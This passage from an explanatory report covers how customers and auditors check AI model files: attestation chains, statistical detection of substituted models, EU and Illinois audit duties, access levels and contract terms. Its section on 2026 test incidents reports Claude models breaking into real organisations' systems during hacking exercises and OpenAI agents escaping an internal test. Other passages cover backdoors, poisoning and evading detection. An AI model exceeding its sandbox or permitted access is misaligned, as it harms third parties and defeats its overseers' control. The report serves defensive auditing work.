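Without the last step, the host could use a protected machine to pass the check and serve customers from an ordinary machine running a cheaper model. The server program must also be trustworthy, because the chip attests only to which program it started, and that program hashes the model. The report should also cover chat templates, adapters and launch options.

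*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for connecting all these records. A provider would sign five statements, about the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the deployment and each answer. Each statement would contain the hash of the one before, so a customer could trace an answer back to a dataset. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not adopted it as one. The draft has an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

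The statement about training data uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, a provider can prove that one document was in the collection by revealing about 24 hashes. Proving that a poisoned document was absent is harder.

The draft's main weakness is that the provider signs nearly everything. A dishonest host could run a cheap model and sign its answers with the expensive model's hash, unless the signing key stays inside protected hardware. The draft has a field for a hardware report, but its check of the whole chain doesn't verify that report. For quantized models, verifiers are supposed to look for unusually large rounding errors. This would probably miss the GGUF attack by Egashira and colleagues, which uses ordinary rounding.

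### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Many providers offer only an interface for sending prompts, with no hardware report. One threat Sharif lists is silent substitution, in which a provider replaces a model with a weaker one to save money. A cryptographic proof for each answer could rule this out, but at the speeds Liang and colleagues report, a customer would wait most of a minute even for a small model.

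A customer who has the genuine weights can use model equality testing to compare the provider's answers statistically with those from their own copy. They send the same prompts to both, many times each, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. They then shuffle the answers between the sets many times, measuring the difference after each shuffle. If almost no shuffle produces a difference as large as the original one, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

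The number of queries needed depends on how similar the models are. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the substitute answers "yes" 50% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing the substitute needs about 190 queries. If the substitute says "yes" 58% of the time, the same error rates require about 4,700. In practice, a tester would combine many prompts, because a substitute may match the genuine model on one question and differ clearly on another.

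A customer who ran the 5% test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from an honest provider. In the 60% and 50% case, about 410 queries a day would reduce that to one false alarm every two or three years, with the same chance of missing a substitute on a given day.

A positive result shows that the answers differ, but not why. The provider may have quantized the model, added hidden instructions or used different sampling settings. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the genuine model.

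## Who requires these reviews, and what access do reviewers get?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Illinois's new audit law expressly requires anyone to inspect a model's weights or adapters. Both require developers of the largest models to protect them, and from 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit of a developer's practices. A company like Tarnbrook gets an artifact review only if it orders one. How much the reviewer can find out depends on how much of the model and its records the supplier is willing to show.

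### Duties to secure, audit and inspect

A law can require a developer to secure its model, to let an outsider audit its practices, or to have someone examine the model files. A developer could meet the first two requirements without anyone checking the weight files for tampering.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to corrupt the training data or a pre-trained component. A provider that builds such a system on a downloaded model could hardly do this without examining the download, so the article implies some form of artifact review but doesn't specify one. The duty hasn't started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Either the provider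 or a designated outside body will assess whether a system complies, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers must evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. They may do the testing themselves. The article doesn't mention inspecting weights for tampering, although a regulator might argue that adequate protection includes it.

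The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. An evaluator with that access could look for a backdoor, but the promise of access doesn't require anyone to do so. The code's security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

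Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it goes further than the earlier California and New York laws by requiring annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties start on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement starts a year later.

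The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", and an auditor checks whether the developer complies. The auditor might therefore ask for access logs or saved hashes. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to examine the weights or test them for a backdoor, and they don't cover an adapter that a stranger has posted on a hub. Tampering with weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury, so a backdoor that only stole passwords would normally go unreported.

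| Instrument | Applies from | Duty to secure the model | Outside audit | Inspection of weights or adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | For some systems | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Yes | No | Absent |
| EU code of practice | On signing | Yes, for signatories | Access for outside evaluators | Possible, not required |
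| Illinois act | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yearly | Absent |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary | None reported |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord listed in the last row. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. The Illinois act lets developers instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits, but a voluntary accord would be hard to classify as one.

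The documents that deal most directly with model files are also voluntary. They come from the national cyber agencies, the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP, which all recommend checks on the artifacts themselves. In the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, by contrast, compliance regimes enforce security standards. RAND, a US research organisation, drew on these sectors for a report on how AI developers could improve their security.

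Tarnbrook's base model probably doesn't bring its maker under any of the duties aimed at large developers. The Illinois act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold after about 200 trillion tokens and Illinois's after about 2,000 trillion, far more than developers use for a model of that size. Tarnbrook's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system either. A guest commentary for RUSI describes much of the AI supply chain as a grey zone with blurred responsibility, and an anonymous adapter in a support assistant is a clear example.

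### What a reviewer can learn at each level of access

Hurel and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. The middle level adds partial access, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token or being able to fine-tune it. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the weights, activations, training data and the developer's internal documents.

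Dividing up the highest level of access is useful for an artifact review, because a supplier might provide the weights without the data, or let the reviewer read files but not copy them. The table shows how much each arrangement helps answer the four questions.

| Access | Safe to load? | The publisher's file? | Made as claimed? | Hidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | No evidence | Statistical comparison, if the reviewer has genuine weights | Hints about the parent model | Only what the test prompts happen to trigger |
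| Weights in a controlled environment | Yes, if the reviewer can open the original files | Yes, by hash or signature | Parent model, by comparing weights | Scans and activation tests, but no proof of absence |
| Weights, training data and records | As above | As above | Can replay steps or check logs | Can also search the data for poison |
| A copy of the files | Yes, with any tool | Yes | Parent model only | As with controlled access, but for longer and with any tool |

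The last row describes Tarnbrook's reviewer, who can take the GGUF file away and test it for as long as the budget lasts, but has no training data for the adapter. An evaluator at a large AI company, by contrast, may have access to the developer's records but no permission to take anything away. More access to the files can't make up for a lack of training data. The unsuccessful team in Anthropic's auditing exercise also had no access to the training data.

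Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, testers with only an interface can try a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because the explanation lies in a design they can't see. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the weights, internal activations and information about how the developer built the model. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret an audit's result.

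Developers answer that each outsider given access increases the risk that the model will leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A stolen copy of the weights could cost a developer much of what it spent on research, and an intruder who got in through an evaluator might also alter the model.

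Casper and colleagues anticipated the fear of theft and proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run an analysis remotely without seeing the weights, or work at the developer's site under a confidentiality agreement. These safeguards seem a fair answer, but they can weaken the evidence. If the developer's own software computes the hash or extracts the activations, the auditor has to trust that software. An auditor who works on site should at least be allowed to bring a hashing program and a few reference models, and should check that the hash matches that of the model customers receive.

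### RUSI's study of third-party access

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025, to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They rated each combination high, medium or low. The excerpt below covers the kinds of access that matter most to an artifact reviewer.

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
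|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Read weights and other internals | High | Not rated | High |
| Change weights and other internals | Medium | High | Medium |

Permission to change a model's internals has been judged the riskiest kind of access. A reviewer can hash, parse and compare weight files without that permission. Some experiments, such as switching off a suspicious feature, do alter the model, but the reviewer can run them on a disposable copy inside the controlled environment. Hashing the original again at the end would show whether the reviewer had changed it.

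Even prompt-only access has a "high" rating for one risk, that someone will find a way around the model's safety training. The study therefore recommends controls at every level, including logs of each session, credentials that expire automatically, and environments that block exports. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for most of these controls.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which sells access to its own closed models, supported the project, although the study carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's. The study is of limited use for Tarnbrook because it left out open models, whose weights anyone can download without having to steal them.

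There is no agreed definition of "sufficient access", so a developer and an evaluator can both cite the EU code and still disagree about whether the evaluator may see the weights. The UK government reported in September 2025 that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies have no established way of sharing it.

Customers are mostly absent from this debate. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers as three groups that seek access. A company that wants its own reviewer to examine a supplier's closed model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, and would have to negotiate access in its contract.

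### Security Level 3 and the difference between theft and tampering

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 security controls for developers that store valuable weights. The controls address 31 attack routes open to organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue and designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

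The level belongs to a five-step scale from an earlier RAND report, subtitled "Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models". These controls mainly stop people from copying the weights. They also give some protection against tampering, because an insider needs access to a file to change it. According to a separate RAND list of safeguards, secure storage reduces the risk of both copying and tampering.

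But the 262 controls would protect a backdoored model as well as a clean one, for example if someone changed the weights in March and the developer introduced the controls in June. A certificate of compliance with Security Level 3 is therefore evidence about the developer's storage, and a customer should still ask for the hashes and test results for the model itself. *AI Integrity* (2026) addresses such tampering, with a threat model that ranges from sabotage to subversion of AI systems.

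### Can clients rely on the reviewer?

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically.

The specialists are also few, and they know one another. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website also lists Google. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five security levels, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. That isn't improper, since the people who write a standard often understand it best. But if four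 large developers use the same evaluator, one mistake can affect the tests of all four.

Buyers have difficulty judging a reviewer's competence. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. No such standard exists for examining weights and adapters, and an auditor who is good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures may have no experience examining model files.

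Reviewers often have little time. Irregular says its evaluations typically take about 48 to 72 hours, although they involve thousands of simulations or more. The review of the safetensors library took two person-weeks and did not examine any models. The Illinois act sets no minimum length for an audit.

Outsiders will see more of the Illinois audits than of most private reviews. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw, which is close to the disclosure Casper and colleagues wanted. A private client has no such duty. If the adapter's author paid for a review and sent Tarnbrook only the words "no critical findings", Tarnbrook couldn't tell whether the reviewer had loaded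 the adapter or only read its README.

Approval of a model file doesn't carry over to new versions, though an audit of a developer's practices can remain useful for a year even if its models change every month. A contract should state that approval ends when any listed file changes, including the chat template, and specify which tests the reviewer will repeat for a new version. Otherwise the client will be tempted to decide that a change is too small to matter.

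### The misconfigured test environments of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, according to Fortune (2026). Irregular operated the exercise environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet connection, but it did, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

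The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified Irregular on 27 July, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's environment. (The intrusion at Hugging Face that month was a separate failure, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.)

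In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains what went wrong in one exercise. Its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack and checked that the name was unused, but missed a little-known website at a matching address. In a few runs, a model attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools didn't help much because they also flag the attacks the models are supposed to carry out.

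Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The companies describe the cause differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI refers to a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need a controlled connection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying this wasn't a "sandbox escape". A written record of the network settings, agreed before the first run, might have exposed the misunderstanding in time, and would at least have settled whose mistake it was. Irregular now plans a clearer process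 for documenting each test's setup with its customers, and says it needs to revalidate its environments before each run.

Irregular also says that its customers' disclosures all stem from the same issue. The Record quotes a critic who objects that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. The Record also points out that Irregular's post examines only the clash of names, while Anthropic described two other incidents, one involving a PyPI package and one in which a model scanned thousands of targets before breaking into a real company. A client who relied only on Irregular's account would have had an incomplete picture.

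### What the contract should say about later-found errors

Irregular was testing model behavior rather than checking weight files for tampering, but a file review depends just as much on its test environment. Suppose Tarnbrook's reviewer loads the adapter in a sandbox in January and reports no network connections. In April, the reviewer discovers that the sandbox's monitor has missed one type of connection since December. The January result is now much less reliable, and Tarnbrook needs to know that even though nobody attacked Tarnbrook or lost its data.

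A typical contract might not require reviewers to tell a client about a defect they discover while working for somebody else. A commentary in SC Media points out that most notification clauses cover only incidents in the client's own engagement, such as a leaked password. It proposes that reviewers also notify clients of any serious defect in an environment that the clients' tests used, even if they found it during other work. Under the proposal, clients would then have the right to ask which of their past runs the defect affected.

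A reviewer can answer that question only with good records. The commentary recommends a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the intended targets, the model's configuration and safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. The record should also show whether the client shared the environment with other customers. A promise that the environment is isolated cannot replace this record, because the record is needed for cases where the promise turns out to be false.

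For an artifact review, Tarnbrook could adapt these terms as follows:

- For each test, the reviewer records the hashes of the files, the versions of the scanners and loading software, the network rules, the sampling settings and the date.
- If the reviewer later finds an error that could change a result, it tells Tarnbrook within a fixed number of days which tests are affected and which evidence is missing.
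- The reviewer repeats those tests at its own expense if the error was its own, and Tarnbrook treats the old results as withdrawn until then.

The third term isn't in the commentary, and a small firm might charge more to accept it. The parties also have to agree on how long the reviewer keeps the records, because logs that expire after 90 days would be gone by the April discovery. The Illinois act requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Tarnbrook could ask for the same period for the test records, which take up little space compared with the model.
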